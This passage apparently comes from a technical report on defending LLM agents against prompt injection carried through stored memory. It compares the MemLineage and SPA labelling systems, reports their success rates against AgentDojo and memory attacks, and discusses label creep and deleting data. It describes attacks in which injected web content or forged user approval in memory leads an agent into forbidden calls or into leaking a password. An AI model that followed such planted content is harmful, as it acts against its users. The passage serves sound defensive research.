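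In a scripted test of three kinds of memory attack, all three succeeded with no defence, two against signatures alone, and none against MemLineage. The test gave every retrieved entry a weight of 1, which is equivalent to the ordinary join rule, so it doesn't show how well MemLineage works with estimated weights.

There is less evidence from live models. In a two-session test, GPT-5.3-Codex made the forbidden call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though with so few trials the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%. In six pairings of an AgentDojo banking task with an attack, one attack succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with MemLineage. The version of MemLineage that replaces suspect arguments completed five of the six user tasks, while the undefended agent completed two. However, that version took the correct payment details from the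 benchmark's own answers, which stood in for a trusted source such as a bank's invoice records.

The basic operations take less than a millisecond each, but having a second model estimate the weights adds a model call every time the agent saves something. MemLineage tracks only integrity, so it would keep Monday's note labeled untrusted, but another system would have to keep the password within the team.

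### SPA: stored labels and plans checked in advance

SPA, which Girrens and Wang (2026) present in *SPA*, carries both kinds of label from one request to the next. It works as follows:

1. For each request, a planning model writes one complete plan before any tool runs. The planning language has only six kinds of step, so a program can see which data each step uses.
2. The program works out the label of every value in the plan by joining the labels of its inputs. Steps inside a branch also inherit the label of its condition, as with a program-counter label.
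3. If a step would break a tool's policy, the program rejects the whole plan. The planning model gets no feedback and no second attempt.
4. If the plan passes, a simple interpreter runs it. Afterwards, the system stores each result in three parts: the content, the label and a description of what the result is.
5. For the next request, the planning model sees only the descriptions. A later plan can retrieve a stored result, and its old label returns with it.

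On Monday, SPA would store the diagnosis of the database fault as "team, untrusted", with a description such as "probable cause of the connection error". If the developer asks on Tuesday for a public post about the cause, the planning model can find the diagnosis by its description without reading the diagnosis itself. The program then rejects the plan because the post would use data that the public is not allowed to read. No actions have run at that point, so none need to be undone.

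A drawback of checking in advance is that the program has to predict a result's label before the tool returns it. SPA bases the prediction on a fixed policy for each tool and the labels of the tool's inputs. A tool that reads both public and confidential files would probably need the strictest label for all of them.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo and on their own version, which splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five requests.

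| Version of SPA | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | Divided tasks: completed | Divided tasks: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans without label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Plans with label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The checks cut task completion by almost half, mainly because many tasks use outside data in a consequential action, which the integrity rule forbids. They stopped only four more attacks out of 949 on AgentDojo, because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks. The 0.2% in the last column is about two runs, and Girrens and Wang report two runs in which the benchmark counted a success although SPA had rejected the plan.

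The attacks also did little to test the memory. Even when the planning model could read the stored content itself, without label checks, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Attacks designed to stay dormant in memory might succeed much more often, and Girrens and Wang name such attacks as future work.

Hiding the stored content did not prevent the agent from using it. When an earlier request had stored the necessary result, later plans retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without label checks and in 89.9% with them. Across all cases, including those in which nothing had been stored, the rates were 80.1% and 73.4%.

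### Label creep over months

Durable labels prevent a new session from laundering old data, but they also remove the fresh start that used to end label creep. Suppose an agent has 100 notes, ten of them untrusted. In each session it reads five notes at random and writes a new one, which gets the join of their labels. The chance that a session reads at least one untrusted note is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

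so the new note is untrusted with a probability of 41%, although only 10% of the existing notes are. Each such note makes the next session more likely to pick up the label. After 100 sessions, about 43% of the notes would be untrusted, and about 94% of sessions would read at least one. After a year of daily sessions, about three quarters of the notes would have the label, without the agent having read another web page.

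These numbers are invented, and real agents choose notes by relevance. SPA would spread labels more slowly, because a stored result inherits only the labels its own plan step depends on, and the planning model doesn't read the stored content. MemLineage can ignore weak links, at the risk of losing a label that matters. There are no published results for either system over months of use. In SPA's longest test, which had only five requests, label checks already reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half.

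A person could review old notes and endorse the harmless ones. One review would benefit every later session, whereas approving a tool call helps only once. But a mistaken endorsement also lasts, and it would pass to every note the agent later derives from the endorsed note.

### Deleting the data instead of the label

When a label expires, the data remains but loses its protection. A system could instead delete the data after a fixed time and keep the label for as long as any copy exists. If the agent deletes Monday's note too early, it has to read the configuration file again, which brings back the password with the file's label, whereas a label that expires too early may let the agent publish the password. The argument from falling retention also holds if the data is deleted, since an agent can't reveal text it no longer has.

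The agent could avoid most of the problem with a password by never saving it. The note could instead contain the location of the configuration file, which the agent can reopen when it needs the settings. Deletion suits data that the agent can fetch again, but is a poor choice for results that took hours to produce.

Finding every copy of the password is difficult because it may also be in the conversation log, a compaction summary and a script the agent wrote. A lineage graph like MemLineage's could list the entries that may derive from the configuration file, so the system can delete them too or have the model rewrite them without the file. MemLineage keeps a permanent record of each deletion and a cryptographic fingerprint of the deleted entry, so an attacker can't secretly remove evidence.

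Deleting only the source can make matters worse. In Dabirsiaghi's test, compaction discarded the web page but kept the claim that the user had approved the command. The agent then could not tell from its context where the approval had come from. A system that deletes the web page from Monday's session should therefore also delete the advice in the note, or keep the note's "untrusted" label.
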